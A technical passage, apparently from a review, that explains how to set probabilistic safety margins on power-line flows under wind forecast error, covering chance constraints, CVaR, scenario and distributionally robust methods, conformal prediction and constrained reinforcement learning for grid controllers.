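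The worst-case margin for this line was 60 MW, based on a maximum error of 2.4 MW at each farm. Two of the probabilistic margins at 0.1% are larger because they are based only on the spread and perhaps the shape of the errors, and not on the limit set by each wind farm's capacity. A probabilistic margin can therefore be more cautious than a worst-case one, and an engineer who has a reliable bound on the error should use that bound.

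Normality may be a better assumption for the error in a line's flow than for the error at a single wind farm, since a sum of many weakly correlated errors tends towards a normal distribution. On Austrian forecast data with ε = 10%, Roald and colleagues found that the normal multiplier gave a violation rate close to 10%, even though statistical tests rejected normality. This result is useful evidence that the multiplier works at ε = 10%, but little evidence that it works at 0.1%.

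### The probability behind a fixed band

The same calculation run backwards gives the violation probability that a fixed band implies. With normal errors it is

ε = 1 − Φ(m/σ).

For a 10 MW band and σ = 4 MW, m/σ is 2.5 and the violation probability is 0.6%. In unsettled weather with σ = 8 MW, m/σ falls to 1.25 and the probability rises to 10.6%. On a calm day with σ = 2 MW, the probability is below one in three million. An operator who keeps the band constant therefore accepts very different risks from day to day, usually unintentionally.

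The violation probability also depends on the error distribution. At σ = 4 MW, the 10 MW band implies a violation probability of 1.2% with the Student's t distribution in the table. If the engineers know only the mean and variance of the errors, they can guarantee only that the probability is at most 13.8%. If they also know that the errors are unimodal, this bound falls to 6.1%.

Bienstock and colleagues tested a fixed band of this kind on a 39-bus model of the New England grid. They ran a standard dispatch with a 10% buffer on every line limit and wind supplying 30% of the power. Five lines still exceeded their limits more than 5% of the time. Fixing this required cutting wind to 5%, and generation then cost almost five times as much as under the chance-constrained dispatch, which kept the full 30%. This ratio probably overstates the advantage of the chance-constrained method, because the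 model treats wind as free, which makes curtailment look expensive, and because a sensible operator would first have widened the buffer on those five lines.

A chance constraint also gives the wrong margin if σ is wrong. Suppose the true value is 5 MW but the controller uses 4 MW. The 6.6 MW margin then leads to violations in 9.4% of intervals instead of 5%, and the 12.4 MW margin in 0.7% instead of 0.1%, almost seven times the stated rate. To guard against this, Bienstock and colleagues let the mean and variance lie anywhere within a set and require the chance constraint to hold for every combination in it. Someone has to choose how large the set is. If it allows a mean error of up to 1 MW and a σ of up to 5 MW, the 5% margin becomes 1 + 1.645 × 5 = 9.2 MW.

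### Several lines and many intervals

An individual chance constraint limits the probability that one line exceeds its rating, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability that any line in a group does. If 20 lines each have a 5% probability of overload and their errors are independent, at least one line is overloaded in 64% of intervals. If the errors always move together, that share falls to 5%.

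*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) showed that a joint constraint can also have a deterministic equivalent under certain restrictions, though a nonlinear one. It is simpler to divide the permitted violation probability among the lines. This keeps the joint probability within the limit because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. If 20 lines share 5% equally, each line gets 0.25%. With normal errors, this gives k = 2.81 and a margin of 11.2 MW at σ = 4 MW, compared with 6.6 MW for an individual constraint at 5%. If only the mean and variance are known, each line needs a margin of about 80 MW.

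An equal split is wasteful because most lines are far from their limits. If only three of the 20 lines have any real chance of an overload, each can have almost 1.7%, and its margin falls to 8.5 MW. *Bridging probabilistic forecasts and power system optimization considering uncertainty* (Ding, 2023) describes finding the best split as an NP-hard problem, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Ding approximates the best split with an evolutionary algorithm for networks of solar-powered microgrids, and reports that the result was less conservative than other methods and still reliable on new data.

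A violation probability also needs a unit of time. There are 288 five-minute intervals in a day, so a violation probability of 1% per interval means an average of 2.9 violations a day, or about 1,050 a year. An operator who wants an average of one violation a year needs a probability of about 0.001% per interval. If the errors are normal, k is 4.28 and the margin is 17.1 MW. If the operator knows only the mean and variance of the errors, k is about 324 and the margin is nearly 1,300 MW.

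Violations with the same average frequency can be scattered or clustered. At 1% per interval with independent errors, 94% of days have at least one violation. If each error instead lasts an hour before the next is drawn, only 21% of days have one, but every violation lasts an hour. Both cases average 2.9 violating intervals a day. For a line that overheats within minutes, an hour of overload is far more dangerous than twelve separate overloaded intervals with time to cool in between. The violation probability is therefore a good proxy for thermal risk only if errors change quickly compared with the line's temperature.

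The probability of a violation after an outage is conditional on the outage happening. If the neighbouring line trips once a year, a 5% violation probability means an overload immediately follows a trip about once in 20 years. Someone who read the 5% as a rate per interval would think the line far less safe than it is.

### The size of a violation

Under a chance constraint, an overload of 0.1 MW counts as much as one of 20 MW. For example, suppose two lines both have σ = 4 MW, one with normal errors and the other with Student's t errors. With the 5% margins from the table, each line is overloaded in 5% of intervals. The average overload in those intervals is 1.7 MW with normal errors and 3.0 MW with Student's t errors, although the line with Student's t errors has the smaller margin.

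The usual remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance. At level ε, it is the mean loss in the worst ε share of cases. If the loss is the amount by which the flow exceeds its prediction, the constraint becomes

F̂ + CVaR_ε(e) ≤ 100,

so that the flow averages at most 100 MW over the worst 5% of intervals. For normal errors CVaR_ε(e) = σφ(k)/ε, where φ is the standard normal density and k is the multiplier from the chance constraint. This gives a margin of 8.3 MW on the first line. The second line now needs the larger margin, 9.1 MW, because the calculation includes its heavier tail.

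A controller that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint at the same ε, because the average of the worst 5% of errors is at least as large as the smallest of them. On the line with normal errors, the CVaR constraint reduces the violation probability to 2.0%. If only the mean and variance are known, the two constraints require the same margin. In the worst distribution for the chance constraint, the worst 5% of errors are all 17.4 MW, so their average is also 17.4 MW.

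Bienstock and colleagues mention CVaR but consider the chance constraint a better match for line tripping, which depends on how long an overload lasts. This argument is only partly convincing, because they also note that a line heats faster the more it is overloaded.

Another option is to weight each violation by its size. Roald, Misra and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies*, multiply the probability of each overload by a weight that rises with its size, and limit the total. If the weight is the overload itself in megawatts, the constraint limits the mean overload, counting intervals without one as zero. For normal errors the mean overload is

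σ[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))].

Suppose the operator accepts a mean overload of 0.1 MW. At σ = 4 MW, the margin must be 6.3 MW, and violations can occur in 5.8% of intervals. At σ = 8 MW, the margin must be 14.8 MW, and violations can occur in only 3.2% of intervals because they tend to be larger.

Roald, Misra and colleagues used a standard network model with two groups of wind farms to compare an ordinary chance constraint with two that weight overloads by size, one linearly and one quadratically. The three plans cost within about 0.1% of each other. On the line with the largest overloads, the quadratic weight almost eliminated those above 5 MW. The linear weight also reduced large overloads there, but it allowed more small ones on two of the three congested lines. Whether weighting is an improvement depends on the equipment. A line with a thermal limit tolerates small overloads, but a relay that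 trips at a fixed threshold responds to any violation, so an ordinary chance constraint describes it better.

Weighted constraints also have a computational advantage. If the weight is a convex function of the overload, the constraint is convex for any error distribution and for many response rules, including rules that call on extra reserves once the wind deviation passes a threshold. A solver can then find the best plan without getting stuck at a local optimum.

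### Nonlinear power flow

The derivation of the margin assumed that each megawatt of error has a fixed effect on the flow. This holds in the line-flow models of Roald, Bienstock and their colleagues because those models use the DC approximation, which sets every voltage to its nominal value, assumes small phase-angle differences between neighbouring buses, and neglects losses. Under the full power-flow equations, the effect is not fixed.

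Suppose the flow on the 100 MW line is F̂ + e + 0.01e², so that an error of 10 MW raises it by 11 MW. Even if e is normally distributed, the flow is not, because its mean is 0.16 MW above the prediction and its upper tail is longer than its lower one. The line is overloaded in 6.1% of intervals instead of 5% with the 6.6 MW margin, and in 0.27% instead of 0.1% with the 12.4 MW margin. The slight curvature therefore makes little difference at the 5% target but almost triples the violation rate at the 0.1% target.

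The correct margins are easy to find in this example because the flow rises with the error throughout the relevant range. Inserting the 6.6 MW error into the formula gives a margin of 7.0 MW, and inserting the 12.4 MW error gives 13.9 MW. This shortcut is usually unavailable when many errors enter the equations separately. Engineers can then linearise the equations around the forecast operating point, or estimate the violation probability by simulating a sample of errors. A linearisation is accurate only near that point. Because the controller's decision moves the operating point, engineers have to recalculate σ whenever the plan changes, and the constraint may no longer be convex.

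The DC approximation cannot produce a voltage margin because it holds every voltage constant. Bienstock and colleagues left out voltage limits because they considered them rarely important in the normal operation of a transmission grid. But voltage is often the binding limit in a local network with a lot of solar power. Mieth (2021) therefore uses separate nonlinear formulations for transmission and distribution networks in *Risk-Aware Control, Dispatch and Coordination in Sustainable Power Systems*. A neural network that predicts voltages or flows is also nonlinear, so an error spread measured at one operating point may be wrong at another, even when the weather and the forecast are equally good.

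## Margins computed from samples: scenarios, ambiguity sets and conformal prediction

For the same standard deviation, the 5% margin on the 100 MW line ranged from 6.0 to 17.4 MW, depending on the assumed shape of the error distribution. An operator with a record of past errors can compute the margin directly from that record, without assuming a shape.

Suppose the record for the 100 MW line holds 100 forecast errors, and the five largest are 7, 7.5, 8, 9 and 11 MW. These values would be typical of normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 MW, for which the correct margin at ε = 5% is 6.6 MW. But the operator has only the 100 errors and doesn't know their distribution.

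### The scenario approach

The scenario approach replaces the chance constraint with one ordinary constraint per sampled error. The optimiser looks for the cheapest decision x that satisfies

g(x, e_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where g is positive when a limit is violated. On the 100 MW line this means F̂ + e_i ≤ 100 for all 100 errors. Only the largest one matters, so the margin is 11 MW. When the optimiser sets many generators at once, several samples can shape the plan. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, define the support set as the samples whose removal would change the solution.

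A plan that is safe for N past errors may still fail for the next one. *Optimal Operation of Power Systems with Energy Storage under Uncertainty* (2021) gives a widely used sufficient number of samples for convex problems:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here d is the number of decision variables, and β is the chance that the guarantee fails because the sample is unrepresentative. For ε = 5%, β = one in a million and d = 10, the formula gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 samples. Of these, only 276 are needed to lower β from one in a thousand to one in a million. Lowering ε to 0.1% raises the total to 47,631.

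The formula is also loose. O'Sullivan and colleagues state the result behind it, which bounds the chance that the true violation probability exceeds ε by

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i}.

With ten variables and ε = 5%, this sum drops below one in a million at 643 samples. They also show that the violation probability, averaged over all possible draws, is at most d/(N + 1). With 953 samples that is about 1%, so an operator willing to accept 5% pays for a plan that is on average more than four times safer than required.

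The solution depends on which samples the operator drew. With a single decision variable, 270 samples are enough for ε = 5% and the same β. If the errors are normal with σ = 4 MW, the largest of 270 errors has a median of 11.2 MW and falls between 9.2 and 14.2 MW in 90% of draws. Two operators with identical lines and weather statistics could easily get margins several megawatts apart, even if both followed the method correctly.

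The operator can recover some of the lost capacity in two ways. One is to discard r extreme samples by a prescribed procedure, which raises the average bound to (r + d)/(N + 1). The other is to solve the problem first and then count the support scenarios, because a plan that depends on few of them carries less risk than d alone would suggest. *Accelerating Chance-constrained SCED via Scenario Compression* (2024) applies a recent bound of this second kind to the dispatch of power stations under outage constraints.

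The guarantee needs independent samples from the distribution that the controller will meet in operation, and constraints that are convex in the decision. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) extends it to some non-convex problems, including the choice of which power stations to switch on. The method suits neural networks less well, because their constraints are not convex in the weights. Even if they were, d would have to count every weight, so a small network with 10,000 weights would need over 400,000 samples at ε = 5%. Designers can more sensibly apply the method to a small optimisation problem that follows the network, or to a single margin parameter.

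### Wasserstein sets

An ambiguity set is a collection of distributions, and the chance constraint must hold for all of them. The bound of 17.4 MW came from one such set, which uses only the mean and variance of the recorded errors. Other sets use the whole record by including every distribution within a chosen radius of the empirical distribution, which gives each of the 100 errors a probability of 1%.

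The Wasserstein distance is one way to measure that radius. *Data-Based Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimal Power Flow* (Guo, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the minimum cost of transporting probability from one distribution to another. Moving 1% of probability from an error of 8 MW to one of 10 MW has a transport cost of 0.01 × 2 MW = 0.02 MW.

The effect on the margin is easy to work out for one line. To break a 5% limit, a distribution needs more than 5% of its probability above the margin m. The cheapest way to get there is to move the five largest errors up to m. The margin is therefore safe if that move costs at least the radius θ. With m = 12.5 MW, the five errors have to move by 5.5, 5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5 MW, which costs 0.2 MW in total. A radius of 0.2 MW thus requires a margin of 12.5 MW. Whenever the margin lies above all the recorded errors, the rule is

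m = (mean of the worst ε share of errors) + θ/ε.

Each additional 0.1 MW of radius adds 2 MW of margin at ε = 5% and 100 MW at ε = 0.1%, where the same record with θ = 0.2 MW would require a margin of 211 MW. The operator can prevent such large margins by excluding physically impossible errors. If no error can exceed 60 MW, the margin never needs to be larger than that, but the method then gives the same answer as the worst case.

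The radius is therefore the most important choice, and theory is of limited help with it. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017) quotes a formula under which the true distribution lies inside the set except with probability β:

θ = D√((2/N) ln(1/β)),

where D is the width of the range of possible errors. On the 100 MW line, D is 120 MW because errors can be anywhere from −60 to 60 MW. Even with 1,000 samples and β = 5%, θ is 9.3 MW, and the margin at ε = 5% is the full 60 MW. The paper reports the same experience: with a reasonable amount of data, the formula was too conservative to give a noticeable advantage over ordinary robust optimisation, and a tighter one had to replace it.

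Most practitioners tune the radius on data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) describes a form of cross-validation that computes a bound for each of many candidate radii on one part of the record, then keeps the smallest radius whose bound agrees with the held-out part. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) also uses cross-validation. The resulting radius is much smaller than the one the formula gives, but the formula's proof no longer covers it. At ε = 0.1%, a held-out set of a few hundred errors will also usually contain no violation to check against.

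Maghami, Ursavas and Cherukuri (2022), in *A two-step approach to Wasserstein distributionally robust chance- and security-constrained dispatch*, convert the ambiguity set into an uncertainty set. They first construct a region of wind outputs that has a probability of at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the Wasserstein set. They then solve an ordinary worst-case problem over that region. This gives the operator a worst-case margin over a set with a stated minimum probability, which the "five farms out of 25" rule did not provide.

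The region is the intersection of several slabs. One slab per wind farm limits that farm's output. Other slabs limit variation along the directions in which the recorded outputs varied least, which excludes combinations that correlated farms rarely produce, such as one farm far above its forecast while its neighbour is far below. Each slab gets an equal share of ε, so the split depends on the number of slabs and not on the number of lines or outages. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Look-Ahead Economic Dispatch* (2020) had split ε over the uncertain quantities in a similar way, but with a box that ignored correlation.

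Maghami and colleagues tested the method on a 24-bus network with six wind farms and 34 possible outages, at ε = 5%. They drew 50 samples, solved the problem, counted violations on a large validation set, and repeated this 50 times. At small radii, their region cost less than the box and had nearly the same violation frequency. Both cost more than the scenario approach but violated the limits less often. Larger radii raised the cost and reduced violations further. The researchers suggest that operators use a plot of this trade-off to choose a radius.

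The comparison with the scenario approach is not quite fair, because 50 samples are far too few for its guarantee, even with one decision variable. The computing times are more informative. The scenario problem took 6 minutes with 50 samples and 94 minutes with 200, because each sample adds almost 4,400 constraints. The two-step method took about 13 minutes in both cases. The test contains no extreme errors, because the simulated wind farms stayed between 80 and 120 MW, although they could physically produce anything from 0 to 200 MW.

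### Relative-entropy sets

Relative entropy compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. For a record of S errors and a distribution that gives error i the probability p_i, the set of radius r contains all distributions with

−(1/S) Σ ln(S·p_i) ≤ r.

A distribution in the set can make bad errors more likely than they were in the record and give some probability to errors that never occurred. The size of those unseen errors does not affect the distance, whereas in a Wasserstein set larger ones increase it more.

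*Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (Brock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chance constraint over this set is equivalent to requiring the plan to be safe for k of the S samples. The optimiser chooses which k, and a formula links k to ε. Operators therefore choose a number of samples instead of tuning a radius. In the paper's worked example, an operator with 100 samples who wants the limits to hold 90% of the time must enforce them for 98 samples, because the formula gives ε = 9.2% for 98 and 10.9% for 97.

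At a 10% target, the operator of the 100 MW line could ignore the errors of 9 and 11 MW and keep a margin of 8 MW. At 5%, the formula requires all 100 samples, so the margin is 11 MW. The guarantee is slightly weaker than these targets suggest because the theorem adds a term for sampling error. When 98 of 100 samples are enforced, this term is about 1.2 percentage points, which brings the total to 10.4%. For continuous errors, even this total holds only approximately unless the record is long.

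Brock and colleagues tested the rule on networks with 14 and 300 buses, using 200 and 300 samples to make the plans and 10,000 new ones to check them. The observed satisfaction rates stayed above the targets. On the 14-bus network, a competing method based on means and variances produced no violations at any ε, but its plans cost over 0.6% more than a plan that was safe for all of 10,000 sampled errors. A Wasserstein method with a tiny radius was also considerably more conservative. Another Wasserstein method, based on CVaR, produced plans that cost slightly less than those from the relative-entropy rule at small ε and slightly more at large ε, but it took about ten times as long. The 300-bus problems took less than ten seconds each on a laptop.

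These are good results for such short records. However, the test errors came from the same clipped normal distribution as the planning samples, so the experiments show how well the rule performs with a small sample but do not test it with a record that no longer represents the weather.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin by ranking errors. The operator keeps n cases out of the model's training data, computes the model's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at rank

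p = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 errors and ε = 5%, p is 96. The 96th smallest error is the fifth largest, so the margin is 7 MW.

The proof assumes that the 100 calibration errors and the next error are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The next error is then equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. It exceeds the 96th smallest calibration error only if it has one of the top five ranks, which happens with probability 5/101, or just under 5%. This argument does not depend on how the model works, so a neural network with poor predictions still gets a valid margin, though a wide one. That makes the method attractive for controllers whose errors engineers cannot derive from physics.

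The rule gives a finite margin only if p is at most n, which requires

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

At ε = 5%, 19 calibration points are enough. At ε = 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error in the record. With 998 points, p would be 999, but the record would contain only 998 errors. An operator who wants an average of one violation a year in five-minute intervals needs 105,119 points, which is a full year of data.

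The 7 MW conformal margin is smaller than the 11 MW from the scenario approach because its guarantee is weaker. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that conformal prediction is a scenario problem in which the margin is the only variable and the largest errors are discarded, and *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same connection. The 5% in the conformal guarantee is an average violation probability over all the calibration records the operator could have drawn. For about 44% of records with 100 errors, the true violation probability is above 5%, and for one in 20 it is above 8.9%. Keeping all 100 errors gives the 11 MW margin and lowers that 44% to 0.6%. With 999 points at ε = 0.1%, the true violation probability is above the target for 37% of records and at least about three times the target for one in 20.

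The margin can also vary with the forecast. In conformalised quantile regression, the model predicts a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each case, and the operator ranks the scores

s = max(l − y, y − u),

where y is the actual value. As *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) explains, the score is positive when the actual value lies outside the interval, and it grows with the distance. The operator then moves both bounds outwards by the score at rank p, or inwards if that score is negative. For a line with only an upper limit, y − u is enough.

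### Average coverage and windy days

A conformal margin keeps the violation rate below ε on average over all conditions, but the rate can vary widely between conditions. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 MW in the 10% of intervals that are windy and 3.3 MW in the rest, so that it is still about 4 MW overall. A margin of 6.2 MW then gives a violation rate of 5% overall, but 3% in calm intervals and 22% in windy ones. The line runs close to its rating mainly when it is windy, so the overload rate in the intervals where the margin matters is more than four times the stated 5%.

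*Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) gives the same warning, and Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, measured the effect at two British wind farms. He calibrated the 90% intervals of six forecasting models, from a simple persistence rule to a large pretrained model, on up to 1,000 recent scores. Calibration brought every model's average coverage close to 90%, often with only slightly wider intervals. At one farm, the coverage of a day-ahead model based on decision trees rose from 83% to 90%, while its average interval widened from 38% to 41% of the farm's capacity. But several models' intervals covered too many cases in light wind and too few in strong wind.

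The remedy is to calibrate each wind regime separately. Somers split the cases by forecast wind speed and counted 11 metres per second or more as strong wind. Day-ahead coverage in strong wind rose to between 87% and 92% for all six models, and the intervals became 2% to 4% narrower overall. The energy outside the intervals in strong wind fell by more than 40%.

However, the operator can sort cases only by the forecast. In 16% of the periods that turned out to have strong wind, the forecast had predicted moderate wind. Coverage in those periods was about 55%, whether the intervals were uncalibrated, calibrated overall or calibrated by regime. Almost all of the energy that the intervals missed in strong wind was above the upper bound, which is the direction that overloads an export line. Somers excluded periods when the farms were curtailed, which are most common in strong wind, so the figures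 leave out some of the hours that matter most to a grid operator.

Separate calibration also needs more data. On the 100 MW line, only about ten of the 100 recorded errors would be from windy intervals, too few for any finite margin at ε = 5%. At ε = 0.1%, the operator would need 999 windy intervals, or about 10,000 intervals in all.

### Intervals trained on operating cost

A margin with exactly 5% violations may not be the cheapest. An error at a wind farm next to a flexible generator costs little to correct, while the same error behind a congested line may be expensive. In *Prescribed Robustness in Optimal Power Flow*, Mieth and Poor (2023) therefore train the interval for each wind farm to minimise the system's operating cost.

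The model is a linear function that takes the forecasts of demand and wind and returns the centre and width of each interval. In every training step, the algorithm computes the intervals for a sampled forecast, solves the worst-case dispatch problem, and adds the planned cost to a penalty for errors that exceed the reserves or line margins. It then differentiates through the optimiser to find how a small change in the intervals would change this total, and adjusts the function to reduce it. The operator's dispatch software stays the same, because it only receives an uncertainty set.

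On a 5-bus network, intervals that varied with the forecast lowered the average cost by 10% to 13% compared with the best single set of intervals. When Mieth and Poor moved one wind farm away from a generator that could balance it directly, the trained intervals of both farms became wider. On a larger test system with four wind farms, dispatch cost $3.67 million on average with fixed intervals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past errors. They report that training the intervals saved $1.25 million, while the best fixed percentile saved about $0.58 million. The trained intervals covered shortfalls of wind more than surpluses, because the optimiser curtailed wind when the forecast was very high, and a surplus then made no difference to the cost.

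Such an interval reflects prices as much as uncertainty, so it should not be read as a probability. The researchers also trained a version to keep cases outside the limits to at most 1%. The rate was 1% on the training data and 1.8% on 500 test cases, or nine cases where the target allowed five. The excess could be partly chance. A single fixed set trained for the same target failed in 13% of test cases, too many to attribute to chance. A user who needs a guarantee can widen the trained intervals with the conformal rule on held-out data, but will lose some of the savings.

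### What "distribution-free" still assumes

The literature often calls these methods distribution-free because the errors can have any distribution. However, the recorded errors and the next one must still come from the same distribution and be independent, or at least exchangeable. Grid data often violate this condition. If forecast errors last about an hour, 953 consecutive five-minute errors cover little more than three days, perhaps a single weather system, and provide about as much information as 79 independent errors. For a plan with ten variables, the bound on the average violation probability is then 12.5% instead of 1%. The operator would need 40 days of hourly errors to obtain the 953 independent samples that the formula requires.

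The calibration data also needs to include the effects of the controller's own actions, because a record from quiet days leaves out most of the error in the battery's predicted effect. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) calibrates on runs of the trained controller, which sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and then passes the bound to a safety filter. These runs include the effects of the controller's actions, but only under nominal conditions, so the bound may be too small in harsher ones.

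The table shows how much data each method needs for ε = 5% and ε = 0.1%. The figures for the scenario approach use d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶. Those for relative entropy and conformal prediction are the smallest sample sizes that give a margin below the worst case.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Samples at 5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach | Independent samples; convex constraints | Violation probability at most ε, except in a share β of draws | 953 | 47,631 |
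| Wasserstein set | Independent samples; radius large enough to include the true distribution | Violation probability at most ε for every distribution in the set | Any number, but fewer samples need a larger radius | Same, with a margin that grows as θ/ε |
| Relative-entropy set | Independent samples; some plan is safe for every possible error | Violation probability at most ε plus a sampling term that shrinks with more data | 89 | About 9,100 |
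| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable calibration data and new case | Violation probability at most ε, averaged over records and conditions | 19 | 999 |
| Cost-trained intervals | Training data that represent operation; a realistic price for violations | None without separate calibration | 1,500 in Mieth and Poor's tests | Not tested |

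## Building a probabilistic limit into a learned controller

An optimiser compares the predicted flow on a line with the line's rating before it acts, so designers can subtract a margin from that rating. A neural network that turns measurements directly into commands makes no such comparison, so designers have to build the limit into its training.

### Penalties and cost budgets

The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for overloads from the reward. Suppose the controller of the 100 MW line always plans right up to its tightened limit, each megawatt of margin costs c in lost transmission, and each megawatt of overload costs a penalty of λ. With a forecast error e and a margin m, the average loss is

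c·m + λ·E[max(0, e − m)],

which is smallest when P(e > m) = c/λ. If the penalty is 20 times the value of the lost power, the best policy overloads the line in 5% of intervals, and with normal errors and σ = 4 MW its margin is 6.6 MW. If the price of power doubles and the designers leave the penalty unchanged, the best policy overloads the line in 10% of intervals and its margin falls to 5.1 MW. A penalty therefore implies a violation probability, but this probability changes with prices, and in a real network designers usually have to measure it after training.

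A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) fixes the amount of violation instead of its price. Each step has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the policy must maximise the expected total reward while

E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ budget,

where c(s_t, a_t) is the cost of taking action a_t in state s_t, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the number of states is finite and the designers know the transition probabilities, this is a linear program, because the expected reward and the expected cost both depend linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state.

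A common algorithm for larger problems raises the penalty λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, warn that this can make training unstable, because λ reacts to a shifting balance between reward and safety. They also point out that the controller has less to learn from as violations become rare. At a violation rate of 0.1% per interval, a batch of 512 independent intervals contains no violation 60% of the time.

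Hao and colleagues therefore train on a measure of risk that rises before a violation happens. In its simplest form, the measure is γ^n, where n is the number of steps until the current policy first breaks a limit. With γ = 0.95, it is 0.60 ten steps before a violation and 0.95 one step before. It is zero only in states from which the policy never breaks a limit. This result requires a system without randomness. The researchers tested the method on emergency braking and standard control problems, not on power networks.

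### From an average cost to a probability

If each overloaded interval has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the average number of violations. A CMDP can therefore limit violations to an average of 1% of five-minute intervals, or 2.88 a day, but it does not restrict how they are spread over the days. One policy might overload the line in about three scattered intervals every day, while another might keep it within its rating for 99 days and overload it throughout the hundredth. Both have an average cost of 2.88 a day, so CMDP training will favor the second policy if it transmits slightly more power.

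A chance constraint on the whole day can exclude the second policy. Let C be the number of overloaded intervals in a day, and require

P(C > 12) ≤ 0.1%.

The second policy breaks this limit because it has more than 12 overloads on 1% of days. If errors are independent, the first policy has more than 12 on about one day in 100,000.

Designers who have only CMDP software can still enforce such a constraint by shrinking the cost budget. C is never negative, and it is larger than d whenever the limit d is broken, so E[C] must be at least d·P(C > d). Rearranging gives Markov's inequality:

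P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d.

A budget of E[C] ≤ ε·d therefore keeps the violation probability at or below ε. In the example, the budget is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012 overloads a day, or one every 83 days. The first policy averages 240 times as many, so it exceeds the budget, although its violation probability is only about a hundredth of the permitted value. The inequality is this conservative because it uses only the mean. It is nearly exact only if the cost is nearly always either zero or just above the limit.

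### Bellman distributional certificates

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, enforce the probabilistic limit directly. A violation depends on the cost of the whole trajectory, which cannot be determined from the network's current state alone, so their method adds the remaining safety budget to the state.

Suppose three windy hours remain, and the line is allowed to be overloaded in at most one of them. Running it close to its rating gives a 20% probability of overload in each hour, while running it cautiously gives 5%. One policy is to run the line close to its rating until the first overload and cautiously afterwards.

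The calculation starts with the last hour. A violation is impossible if the line has not yet been overloaded, and has a probability of 5% if it has. With two hours left, the probability is 0.2 × 5% = 1% in the first case and 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% in the second. At the start it is therefore

0.2 × 9.75% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.75%.

The policy meets the 5% limit on violation probability and runs the line close to its rating for an average of 2.44 of the three hours. A fixed schedule that ignores the remaining budget could run the line that close to its rating for only one hour, because two such hours would give a violation probability of 5.6%.

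In general, let q(s, b, h) be the probability of a violation from state s at step h with remaining budget b. If the policy takes action a, then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget after subtracting the cost of the action. Once the budget is negative, q is 1. Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only make a policy look less safe than it is.

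The transition probabilities come from data. For each state-action pair, Lu and Yi consider every distribution within a set relative-entropy distance of the observed frequencies and use the one that gives the highest violation probability. If the data in the example were also consistent with overload probabilities of 25% and 8%, the calculated violation probability would be 5.3%, and the policy would fail the check until the operator collected more data.

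Because these sets of distributions describe the system and not the policy, the same data can be used to check any number of policies, including one that the designers choose after seeing the data. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin on the violation probability itself, so halving ρ requires four times as many samples. Lu and Yi prove that no method of this type can use fewer samples in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

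They tested the method on a simulated 14-bus network with a 48 MWh battery. The battery's charge, the time of day and the load level defined 176 states, and the controller had five charging and discharging actions. Each step received a score that grew with the overload on the most heavily loaded line. The constraint allowed the discounted total of these scores to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of trajectories, and a 15% overload in the first step was enough to reach 0.30.

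With up to 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm never found a policy it could certify. With 1,500, it returned a safe policy in 59 of 60 trials, though not the best one. With 5,000 (4.4 million simulated transitions in total), it found the best chance-constrained policy among the candidates in all 60 trials.

That policy had a return of 4.46376, only 0.19% higher than the 4.45525 of the expected-cost reference, which used the true transition probabilities and a Markov budget of 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. However, the learned version of the expected-cost method needed more data, and produced no policy with 10,000 or fewer samples per pair.

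The gain was much larger in an artificial problem with eight decision states, where the returns were 4.39954 and 3.90793, a difference of 12.6%. A single bad event could incur almost twice the permitted total cost, so the Markov budget ran out while the violation probability was still well below the permitted 13%. But this result took eight million samples per pair. Both comparisons are with the tightened Markov budget. An ordinary cost budget could have given a higher return by allowing rare, high-cost trajectories.

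The guarantee requires finite sets of states and actions and a known maximum number of possible next states. It also assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best certified policy or one close to it. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy exactly is NP-hard. In the grid test, the solver compared only 145 candidates, 144 of which were simple threshold rules, so the test provides little evidence about larger searches.

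The method also needs thousands of samples from every state-action pair, including those that overload a line. No operator would collect these on a real network, so the data have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator rather than the real network. Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With the test's discount factor of 0.85, even a permanent overload of the greatest severity could not use up the budget if it began after the first 20 steps, although it would damage the line as much as one that began earlier.

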